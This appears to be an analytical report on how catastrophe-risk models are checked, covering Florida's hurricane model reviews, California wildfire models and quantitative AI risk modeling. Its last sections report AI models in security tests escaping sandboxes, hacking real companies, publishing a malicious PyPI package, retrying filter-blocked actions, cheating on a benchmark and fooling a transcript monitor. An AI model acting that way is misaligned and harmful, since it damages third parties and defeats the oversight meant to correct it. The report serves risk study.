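The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. Legislators wanted rates that were neither excessive nor inadequate, and thought computer models could improve on older methods. The Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) explains that section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes requires insurers filing residential rates to use methods or models that the Commission has found "accurate or reliable". Insurers can keep using a model for 120 days after the Commission's acceptance of it expires. In 2014 the legislature added flood models to the Commission's work.

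The Commission has twelve members. Seven are the state's insurance consumer advocate; the heads of the state catastrophe fund, the state-backed insurer Citizens and the emergency management agency; two actuaries; and a structural engineer from a state university. The state's chief financial officer appoints the other five: an actuary from a private insurer, and university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer systems and meteorology.

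These members vote on each model, but hired specialists, called the Professional Team, do most of the technical checking. The team visits the vendor and reports whether the model complies with the standards. It is not responsible for judging whether the model is appropriate.

The Commission divides its standards into six groups. The general group covers matters such as the modelers' qualifications. The others cover meteorology, statistics, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial science and computing. A model has to meet every standard. The Commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year.

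### Tests against past storms

Modelers must show that their simulated hurricanes strike each part of Florida about as often as real ones have, and justify any differences. The Commission's reference record covers 125 years. No hurricane made landfall in the state in 74 of those years, and only three landfalls were category 5, the strongest class.

Such a record is a weak test of the rate of the worst storms. A model whose category 5 rate implies an average of 1.5 landfalls in 125 years gives a 19% chance of three or more. A model whose rate implies an average of six gives a 15% chance of three or fewer. A record of three landfalls would be compatible with both models, although one rate is four times the other.

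A model must also reproduce insurers' past losses without bias. The 2025 standards require this comparison to use claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens. It must cover Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian and, if data are available, the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton. Another standard requires the difference between modeled and historical average annual losses to be "reasonable", given the data, but sets no fixed limit.

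The Commission requires sampling error to be below 2.5% of the estimated loss in each county. A vendor can meet this limit by simulating more years, even if the simulated hurricanes occur at the wrong rate.

For the sensitivity test, modelers vary several inputs at once, such as a storm's central pressure, size and forward speed, and measure how strongly each one affects the loss. For the uncertainty test, they estimate how much the variance of the loss would shrink if they knew one input exactly. In the Commission's standard exercise, they use 100 combinations of inputs for each of three hurricanes crossing southern Florida and calculate the damage to identical $100,000 houses at 682 points. In a demonstration by the Professional Team, knowing the distance from the storm's center to its strongest winds would remove 89% of the variance for a category 5 hurricane, but only 17% for a category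 1.

This is useful for deciding which inputs to study further, but it does not test whether the assumed input ranges or the model's equations are right.

### The review of Impact Forecasting's model

Impact Forecasting submitted version 3.0 of its Florida hurricane model on 4 November 2024 and a revised submission on 12 December. On 3 January 2025 the Commission identified one deficiency, a table of hurricane rates with some empty cells. The company corrected it by the deadline.

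The Professional Team then sent the company a letter with 32 numbered items. In one, the team asked why estimated losses for wooden houses had risen by 124% in one Hillsborough County ZIP code but fallen by 48% in one in Monroe County. The company attributed the fall mainly to changes in the modeled wind, and the rise to changes in both wind and vulnerability. The team also asked why wooden homes had lower average losses than masonry ones in several counties, since under the standards they should generally have higher losses. The company replied that the two groups of homes differed in other ways, including their age, roofs and window protection.

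Five reviewers visited from 22 to 25 April and met 19 people from Impact Forecasting and its parent company, Aon. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), they went through the standards one by one and read the source code that calculates winds, the pressure on roofs and walls, and demand surge (the rise in repair costs after a disaster). They also traced equations from the documentation to the variables in the code, and examined claims data, test results and the résumés of new staff.

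The company told the reviewers about two errors it had already found. One was a bug in a new feature that estimates the chance of a building having any loss at all. Staff found it when they noticed odd losses for contents and living expenses while preparing one of the Commission's required forms. The reviewers compared the old and new code and checked the tests of the correction. The other error came from copying figures into a form by hand, and staff found it while answering the reviewers' letter. The company promised to automate that step. It also discussed the need for better software testing with the reviewers and showed them a plan for it.

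The new version raised estimated average annual losses statewide by 20.1%, mostly because of changes to the simulated hurricanes and their winds. The reviewers examined the reasons for the increase and maps of where losses had changed.

They also looked at comparisons between modeled losses and claims from Irma, Michael and Ian. But the company had already used claims from those hurricanes to adjust its damage formulas, so the agreement is at least partly a result of calibration. A stricter test would compare version 3.0's modeled losses with claims from Helene and Milton, which are not among the storms listed for that adjustment, before the company uses those claims to revise the model.

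The team dealt with uncertainty briefly. The company had done no new sensitivity analysis, although it had changed how the model represents the asymmetry of hurricane winds. Existing vendors must submit the 100-combination exercise only if a change to the wind formulas could affect the exercise's conclusions. The Commission will require it from every vendor under the 2027 standards, and at least at every second revision after that.

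Impact Forecasting described the uncertainty in its probable maximum losses as the variation due to sampling. Its catalogue contains 300,000 simulated years, so losses should exceed the 100-year level about 3,000 times. The sampling error in that rate is therefore only about 2%. The uncertainty from having just 125 years of data on real hurricanes is much larger.

The Professional Team verified every standard. The Commission was due to vote in June 2025, and its November report lists the model as accepted under the 2023 standards. To be accepted, a model needs the votes of a majority of the members present on every standard. Members usually vote on a group of standards at once, but any member can ask for a separate vote on one of them. A vendor whose model is rejected can appeal within 30 days.

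The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepts models for a limited period. It accepted an earlier version of Impact Forecasting's model in June 2021 under the 2019 standards, and that acceptance was due to expire on 1 November 2023, according to a letter the Commission posted in 2023. Models accepted under the 2021 standards were due to expire on 1 November 2025, according to the Commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2021 Hurricane Standards* (2024). If the Commission kept to this four-year pattern, version 3.0 will expire on 1 November 2027. Vendors seeking acceptance under the 2025 standards had to apply by early November 2026, and the Commission plans to vote on their models between May and July 2027.

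### Trade secrets and public records

Vendors refused to reveal their methods at public meetings because competitors could attend or read the transcript. In 2005 Florida's legislature exempted trade secrets in hurricane models from the state's open-records and open-meetings laws, and in 2019 it made the exemption permanent.

Reviewers can see a vendor's code and claims data but must delete any secret material from their computers before they leave. Commission members discuss the secret material in a closed meeting before the vote, which must be held in public. At the closed meeting, the vendor hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The law requires the meeting to be recorded, but the recording is also exempt from disclosure.

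The public can read the final submission of each accepted model, the Professional Team's report and the transcripts of public meetings. A submission includes average losses by ZIP code and statewide losses for a standard set of insured homes. An outsider could use these figures to compare the accepted models, although the vendors' results for the state catastrophe fund are confidential.

Vendors may withhold other forms, including the new comparison with Citizens' claims and some detailed results on features that protect a house from wind. The public version of a review can also omit how well a model did. The report on Impact Forecasting often states that the team "reviewed" a comparison of modeled and actual losses without giving the result, although the company's own submission includes some of those comparisons with undisguised figures.

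### What "accurate and reliable" means

The statute does not define "accurate" or "reliable", so the Commission defined them itself. Under its definitions, a model is accurate if it meets the standards, which the Commission designed to ensure scientifically acceptable estimates. An accurate model need not conform "exactly to known facts". A model is reliable if it will "consistently produce statistically similar results upon repeated use without inherent or known bias".

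Every accepted model is accurate under the first definition, even if its estimate is far from the true loss. The second definition mostly requires repeatability, but it also rules out known bias. The Commission also finds that an accepted model will produce accurate and reliable losses for the whole state, "given the data and scientific research currently available". This finding means that the Commission judges the model to reflect current knowledge, which may be wrong about the rate of severe hurricanes.

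The accepted models cannot all be right, because their estimates for the same homes differ, sometimes by half. Their assumptions also differ. In 2023 the Commission accepted a model that adjusts for climate change, the first of its kind, according to Applied Research Associates' *ARA Announces Approval of Hurricane Model by Florida Using Climate Conditioning* (2023). Version 3.0 of Impact Forecasting's model makes no such adjustment. The Commission reviews each model separately, so it does not have to decide which is more accurate.

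The Florida Commission is much stricter about changes to a model after acceptance. If a vendor discovers that its clients' software gives a loss more than 1% different from the accepted version in any ZIP code, the Commission suspends the acceptance at once. The vendor then has 60 days to fix the problem. Yet the Commission accepted both version 3.0 of Impact Forecasting's model and the version before it, whose statewide average loss was about 17% lower. Insurers can be confident that they are running the model the Commission reviewed, but much less confident that its losses are right.

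### Does approval improve the models?

The best evidence for the review process is that preparing for it exposes mistakes. Impact Forecasting found its software bug while checking a form that the Commission requires, and its copying error while answering the reviewers' questions. The company might have found both anyway, but a vendor that expects specialists to read its code has a reason to check it first. The reviewers also followed up on improvements to communication and documentation from the team's 2023 report.

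There is much less evidence that approval makes loss estimates more accurate. Testing this would require comparing old, unaltered versions of the models with claims from later hurricanes. The four models in the 2014 actuarial presentation still produced widely different estimates after many rounds of approval. Even if the estimates did converge, the shared standards could be the cause, rather than greater accuracy.

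The cost is also hard to judge. The catastrophe fund pays the Commission's expenses, and each vendor must prepare hundreds of pages of evidence and make its specialists available for several days. This work could discourage small companies from entering the market, although Florida International University has kept its public model accepted since the 2006 standards.

On 1 November 2025, all five Commission seats that the chief financial officer fills were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics, computer systems and insurance finance. The structural engineer was acting chair. The Professional Team still had three meteorologists and two statisticians, so the vacancies need not have weakened its inspections. They matter more for the Commission's vote, because the team is not allowed to judge whether a model is appropriate, and the members who are allowed to had fewer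 specialists to question the team's report.

### California's wildfire models

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires the insurance commissioner to approve rates in advance. It also opens rate filings to public inspection and lets consumers challenge them. Until the end of 2024, insurers had to base the wildfire part of homeowners' rates on their average catastrophe losses over at least 20 years. A new regulation then allowed insurers to use wildfire models if they committed to covering more homes in high-risk areas.

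The California Department of Insurance completed its first review, of Verisk's wildfire model, in July 2025. Reviews of models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's followed. The department's staff and outside advisers examine a model before insurers use it in their filings. The review has a narrower formal purpose than Florida's, which is to determine what information about the model an insurer must provide with a rate application. The department then decides each insurer's rates separately.

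Consumer groups can take part in the review, but they must accept confidentiality terms to see material the vendor treats as secret. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, objects that the models are "black boxes" and that the public is entitled to all the information behind a rate, and it has called for a public model. The department replies that experts can examine a private model without publishing its trade secrets. It also argues that models, unlike an average of past losses, can account for work to protect homes and communities from fire. The department has also supported efforts to develop a public wildfire model.

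Florida's experience suggests that a confidential review can find coding errors and unreasonable assumptions. But outsiders who cannot run the model or publish their criticisms have little chance of showing that the reviewers missed something. With a public model, anyone could test how the assumptions affect the rates, though it could still have the same errors as the private models.

### Validation by the buyer at Lloyd's

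Lloyd's of London, a market in which separate groups of investors called syndicates insure large risks, leaves much of the checking of catastrophe models to their users. Syndicates' managers use the models to help calculate how much capital they need, and Lloyd's expects them to validate any they buy. This follows the principle in the European Union's Solvency II rules that buying a model does not exempt an insurer from the requirements for its own models. Lloyd's expects managers to explain why a model suits their business, test its important assumptions and allow for losses it leaves out.

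Buyers can catch problems that a state review would miss. Florida's acceptance covers residential insurance in Florida, so it is little help to a syndicate that insures hotels in the Caribbean. The syndicate can compare the model with its own claims and check whether the model handles its policies correctly. But buyers rarely see a vendor's code, and may have little time, as the reinsurer that compared models of Chilean earthquakes found.

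### Terrorism models

No state appears to run a comparable public review of terrorism models. Florida's Commission covers only hurricanes and floods. California's new regulation also allows terrorism models in some rate filings, but the reviews the department completed in 2025 were for wildfire.

Reviewers could apply much of Florida's procedure to terrorism models, including the inspection of a vendor's code, damage formulas and claims data. But they would have no equivalent of the 125-year hurricane record for checking the estimated frequency of large attacks.

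## AI risk models built on nuclear and insurance methods

Most developers of advanced AI manage catastrophic risk with capability thresholds. They test a system, and if it scores above a set level, they add safeguards. The scores do not measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Since 2025, a few research groups have tried to supply such methods by borrowing from nuclear engineering and insurance.

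### Adapting the nuclear approach

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the nuclear industry's PRA. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its setting allows it to do and the parts of society it could affect, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate the likelihood with a formula that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

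P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 1% and 2% gives 1 in 10,000. But if an assessor can estimate each of the last two only to within a tenfold range, the result could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore report broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise figures. Their main safeguards are standard scoring rules and a written record of assumptions, which let a second assessor retrace the work but not check whether harm occurs as often as the band implies.

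Touzet and colleagues surveyed risk modeling in five safety-critical industries. They recommend guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable and probability estimates for other risks. Their survey produces no estimate that could be validated.

Several of the same researchers, at the organisation SaferAI, then developed a method that does produce numbers. In the version Murray and colleagues describe, the modeler chooses scenarios and breaks each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes. The modeler estimates these quantities for a world without AI, then picks benchmarks and asks experts how the estimates would change if an AI system could solve tasks of increasing difficulty. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to get a distribution of annual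 harm, much as NUREG-1150 did for reactors.

### A ransomware scenario from start to finish

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the one they publish in full, organised criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, copy and lock their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimate is:

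10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

| Input | Value without AI | What is measured | What the researchers assumed or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Membership of one large network; shares of attacks using certain methods | Membership of other networks; shares of groups with the right skills and targets |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Some counts of successful attacks | Working days per attempt; how many successes a group needs |
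| Chance of success | 6.4% | Surveys of company defences | The probability of each step |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | Typical payment; share of victims who pay | How far the mean payment exceeds the typical one |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | A survey of companies | That the attacks in the survey are representative |

Even the measured figures have problems. The survey of recovery costs asked companies about their most significant attack, so it may overstate the average. Data on attacks are also incomplete, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

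The chance of success is the product of nine uncertain steps:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

Small errors compound quickly when they all go in the same direction. The product would be 15% and the annual harm about $240 million if every step were a tenth more likely to succeed, compared with 2.5% and about $40 million if every step were a tenth less likely to.

The researchers checked the result against total ransom payments. Their figures imply that each criminal brings in about $210,000 a year, or roughly $600 million for the 3,000 people they think do this work. A firm that tracks cryptocurrency put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The comparison gives some support to the estimate of income per criminal, but it does not test the estimate of ten groups, which cancels out of the calculation, or the recovery costs, which make up 80% of the estimated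 harm.

### Adding AI to the estimate

The estimates of AI's effect come entirely from expert elicitation. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level for every combination of input and benchmark task. They then discussed and revised their answers. One specialist gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

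The benchmarks fit some inputs poorly. The researchers tied the size of the ransom to a set of hacking puzzles because some involve cryptography, though they doubt that either of their two benchmarks is very informative about ransom payments. The mapping also stops at the hardest task, so it cannot distinguish a system that barely solves that task from a far more capable one.

Because human experts are scarce, the team used a language model for the other eight scenarios, prompting it to answer as five security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

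Based on the language model's answers, the 90% range for expected annual ransomware losses from criminals using the best AI systems of October 2025 is about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Almost any plausible record of losses would fit that range, so the estimate is hard to refute.

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation for the falls was that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The language model's estimates tended to have narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be as high as 100, so that its mean is 20. If the new estimate is 10, give or take 2, the mean falls to 10 and AI appears to have halved the risk, even though the most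 likely value has not changed.

### The modelers' own checks

To test its review process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave one security expert to review, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, but at 95% confidence this result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. The experiment also shows only that this expert noticed planted errors. The review would probably have missed an honest mistake that the expert shared with the modelers.

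The team also compared the language model's answers with those of two groups of human experts, and found close agreement with one group. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. As a stronger test, they propose registering predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people complete cyber tasks. They also suggest checking whether predicted increases appear in security companies' data on real attacks. Such data would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and attack patterns are changing at the same time and an increase could have other causes.

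### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

These methods need a list of scenarios, and an analyst cannot assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a proposal based on the Federal Insurance Office's survey. The office once used the survey to ask insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material across Atlanta. A permanent team would write similarly detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and underwriters would estimate the loss from each and its annual frequency. The team would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and write another story.

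They divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that have happened. Writing a story moves an event from the first group to the second, and a real disaster moves it to the third. An analyst who speculates adds up the expected losses from the second and third groups. An analyst who relies on history counts the observed losses but notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk, and so falls short by:

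Shortfall = Σ (1 − π) × annual frequency × average loss

In a hypothetical example, observed disasters cost an average of $100 million a year. Underwriters think an imagined disaster would happen about once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, which adds an average of $200 million a year. An analyst who includes all of this imagined risk estimates a total of $300 million a year, while one who includes only a quarter of it estimates $150 million.

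The proof assumes that nobody forgets a story once someone has written it, that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and that the history-minded analyst never estimates the imagined risk better than the underwriters do. It also assumes that disasters occur at random at a steady rate. Under these assumptions, speculation helps most in the early rounds, and its advantage shrinks if the history-minded analyst gradually gets better at imagining disasters.

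The result is weaker than it seems because Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the imagined disaster really happens once in 2,000 years, the true total is $120 million a year, and the history-minded analyst's $150 million is much closer than the speculator's $300 million. Carpenter and colleagues concede that when no catastrophe has occurred, "there is no reality check" on the underwriters, though they do consider what happens if anxious underwriters exaggerate.

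Overlapping stories could also inflate the total. Suppose the team writes ten stories about subway attacks in different cities, and the underwriters give each a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year because they are thinking of subway attacks in general. The total is then 1 in 100 per year, ten times what they meant. Carpenter and colleagues note that the events must not overlap, but a team that writes vivid, specific stories may find this rule hard to follow.

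### What a workshop left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Its authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so it is not an outside review, but participants considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of AI risk modeling. The catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and even in cybersecurity, sources disagree widely about how much damage past attacks did.

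The participants suggested partial substitutes. Modelers can check whether a result changes much when they vary an uncertain input, though a stable result may still be wrong. They can compare individual steps in the model with trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues specify that modelers should make this comparison before adding the trial data to the model, so that it counts as validation rather than calibration. Modelers can also record the evidence for each assumption and revise the model when an assumption fails, rather than on a fixed schedule.

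Another unsolved problem is that most current models treat their uncertain inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a new system will either raise the chance of success at every step to 90% or leave it at 10%, with equal probability. The chance of success at each step then averages 50%. Multiplying the five averages gives about 3%, but the attack's real chance of success is about 30%. The ransomware model reduces this error but does not remove it. Its experts estimate each step for a stated level of AI capability, and each simulation draws all its values from one expert. Modeling every connection between inputs would require many more estimates, since ten inputs form 45 pairs.

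A newer model, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson and others, 2026), represents such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. It also includes defenders, whose responses the ransomware model leaves out. But the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them.

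Participants thought that many models give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of a vast number. Such a model can help compare safeguards but cannot show that the total risk is below a limit. The baseline may also disappear, because once most criminals use AI, nobody will be able to observe how often they would succeed without it.

The report recommends building several models and having more confidence in their results when they agree. As with hurricane models, this works only if the models have different errors, and AI risk models may rely on the same benchmarks and few experts. Using language models as experts raises another concern, because systems of the kind being assessed would help estimate the danger they themselves pose.

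### The dispute over publishing numbers

Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were justified when the data are so poor. They warned that added detail can create a false sense of accuracy, because the results may depend heavily on assumptions with little evidence. The ransomware estimate supports this concern, since raising or lowering each step by a tenth changes the answer sixfold.

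Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts find where they disagree. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm is hard to refute, but one of a tenfold increase looks wrong if losses stay flat. Their own model contains an inconsistency that a reader could not have found in a purely verbal assessment. Two of the three calculations behind the model's estimate of 200 attempts a year assume that 10% of attacks succeed, while the finished model uses 6.4%. Using 6.4% throughout would raise those two results from 350 and 400 attempts to about 550 and 625. This correction would make the model more coherent without showing how many attacks criminals actually attempt.

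The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and consider them more useful for comparing risks. The Lewis group said much the same about WASH-1400. But comparisons can mislead too, as the two scenarios with falling risk show. A reader who ranked threats by the change in estimated risk might give espionage a low priority partly because of the shape of a language model's ranges.

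Precise figures would matter most to a regulator who wanted to set a limit, such as a maximum chance that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates give a 5% chance that expected losses exceed about $1.7 billion, so the chance that they exceed $1 billion must be higher than 5%. Whether a scenario stays within such a limit depends on the upper end of the distribution, where Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the risk. They asked experts about average harm, and people find it hard to judge how much a few extreme attacks would raise the average.

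## Which of these checks could work for AI hazard tests

AI risk modelers have adapted event trees, expert panels and loss simulations from older fields. The checks on those methods are harder to adapt, because each relied on something particular to its field. Nuclear engineers had records of thousands of test starts on similar generators. Seismologists had boulders still standing that strong shaking would have toppled. Florida's reviewers could read a vendor's code and then require insurers to use that version.

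The checks worked best where the record was very long or there were very many trials, and where nobody was trying to get around the safeguards. The cavities at Yucca Mountain contradicted a hazard curve, and the count of core melts ruled out an average rate near 1 in a million. Recorded shaking gave little basis for choosing between three hazard maps of Italy, and the attack record gave no basis for deciding which terrorism model had the right frequency of large attacks.

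The last column of this table is a judgment drawn from those cases, not a published finding.

| Practice | Condition that made it work | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing parts separately | Stable parts and many trials | Partly met: trials are plentiful, but models change within months and attackers adapt |
| Scoring near misses | Compulsory reports and a model of what would have followed | Reporting could meet it; the model of what follows is missing |
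| Evidence of absence | Known exposure, known fragility and a record that would have survived | Within reach for a developer's own logs, not for the outside world |
| Simulation | Smaller real events for comparison | Within reach, through trials with novices and realistic cyber exercises |
| Extrapolating from small events | One mechanism at every size | Not met, and probably out of reach for biological attacks |
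| Comparing rival models | Independent errors | Not met, though modelers could come closer |
| Regulatory approval | Standards, access to internals and renewal at each version | Access is possible in the European Union; standards and timely renewal are missing |

### Testing the parts

A nuclear plant may test a backup generator once a month, but an AI developer can easily collect enough trials by running many copies of a model on the same task at once. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic built simulated tests of similar behavior, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software. In another,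 they gave models ordinary programming work and counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the model was supposed to stay.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
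| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs, the sampling error in the 82% figure for Mythos 5 is only about six percentage points either way. But the rank correlation between the two tests across the eight models is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. The tests measure somewhat different things, and Anthropic warns that the ordering depends on details of its automated tester. Still, neither test provides a single figure for how reckless a model is.

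The models may also recognise a test. In every hacking run where a Claude model caused severe harm, it had concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. When the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed most with how far Anthropic trusted its tests of the model's behavior, because the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results. The error could go in either direction, since a model might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

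A generator's record is useful for years because the plant keeps the same generator, but AI test results go out of date as new models arrive. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and by September the company was testing at least six later models.

Even a good test of one capability covers only part of the path to a disaster. Suppose a modeler multiplies five probabilities to get a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack, and knows each of them to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of:

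3^√5 ≈ 12

If all five errors run in the same direction, none cancel:

3^5 = 243

The range is 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 860 if the errors are independent, and 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors gives a factor of about 70 in either direction from the central estimate. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others, so a modeler who underestimates it at one step will tend to underestimate it at the rest.

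Testers might run enough trials to know one of the five probabilities to within a factor of 1.2. The total uncertainty would then fall from a factor of 12 to about 9 if the errors are independent, or from 243 to 97 if they are all in the same direction. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the four steps that nobody has measured.

### A component or an adversary?

Jackson and colleagues doubt that classical probabilistic risk assessment suits AI without major changes, because it relies on analysts being able to list the possible failures in advance. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error in its output. Attackers and defenders also change tactics, sometimes during a single attack that lasts for weeks. In this respect AI misuse resembles terrorism more than earthquakes, since strengthening one target may lead an attacker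 to choose another but does not change where an earthquake strikes.

Touzet and colleagues are more hopeful about borrowing from older industries. They credit risk modeling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, and suggest that regulators require it for AI. But they concede that engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, whereas developers produce an AI system by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data and have no blueprint for predicting its behavior. They also think that watching a system in the laboratory is unlikely to show how it will behave elsewhere.

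However, some capabilities are about as easy to measure as a component's failure rate. A tester can give a model a program with a known flaw, ask it to break in, check automatically whether it succeeded, and repeat the test from the same starting point. This doesn't require guessing a terrorist's motives. Jackson and colleagues accept that such benchmarks can show whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

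A tester can also replay a real event, which nobody could do with the Browns Ferry fire. Anthropic reran its models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

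Replays also showed how models respond when a filter blocks a dangerous action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions with simple changes, which the filter also blocked. Unlike a pump, a model may look for a way around a safeguard, so the assumption that components are passive can fail even without a human attacker.

The two comparisons probably apply to different parts of the problem. Trials can show whether a particular model can carry out a particular step, at least for that model in that setting. How often people will attempt an attack, and against whom, is the same question that terrorism modelers have not been able to answer. An estimate of annual risk needs both answers, so good capability tests alone cannot validate it.

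### Scoring near misses

Several AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported three incidents in July and found a fourth in August. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's system, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an independent testing company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in a public repository.

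In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt wrongly stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

These incidents resemble the precursors that the NRC scores by estimating the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. In the Mythos 5 incident, the isolation of the test environment had failed, Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and the model had not held back. An analyst would then have to define the accident. California's law on advanced AI offers one possible definition, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as an event that causes more than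 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The analyst would then need a probability for each remaining step. With invented figures, the package might have reached a system where serious damage was possible (1 in 20), the model might have done something destructive there (1 in 50), and the victims might have failed to contain it before losses reached $1 billion (1 in 100):

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00001

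A score of 1 in 100,000 is above the NRC's usual cutoff of 1 in a million. But if two of the three guesses were ten times too high, the true score would be 1 in 10 million, and the event would fall below the cutoff. The NRC can take such numbers from its risk model of each plant. Nobody appears to have a comparable model of what happens after an AI system gets loose on the internet.

Some of the missing probabilities can be measured. For example, Anthropic tested which of its safeguards would have stopped its first three incidents. The filters that block hacking requests in its products would have blocked all three. The filter on dangerous actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

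A third safeguard, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a common-cause failure, since the same faulty argument caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor to fail. An analyst who multiplied the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would get a score that was much too low.

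The eight incidents (four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta) also share a cause in one sense, much as one tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima. Irregular told Axios that the security issues behind the Google incidents had also led to those at other developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one problem in the supply of tests, not four independent failures by the models.

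That reading is too generous to the models. Anthropic leaned towards it in July, but by September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, supports the later view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still took unauthorized actions.

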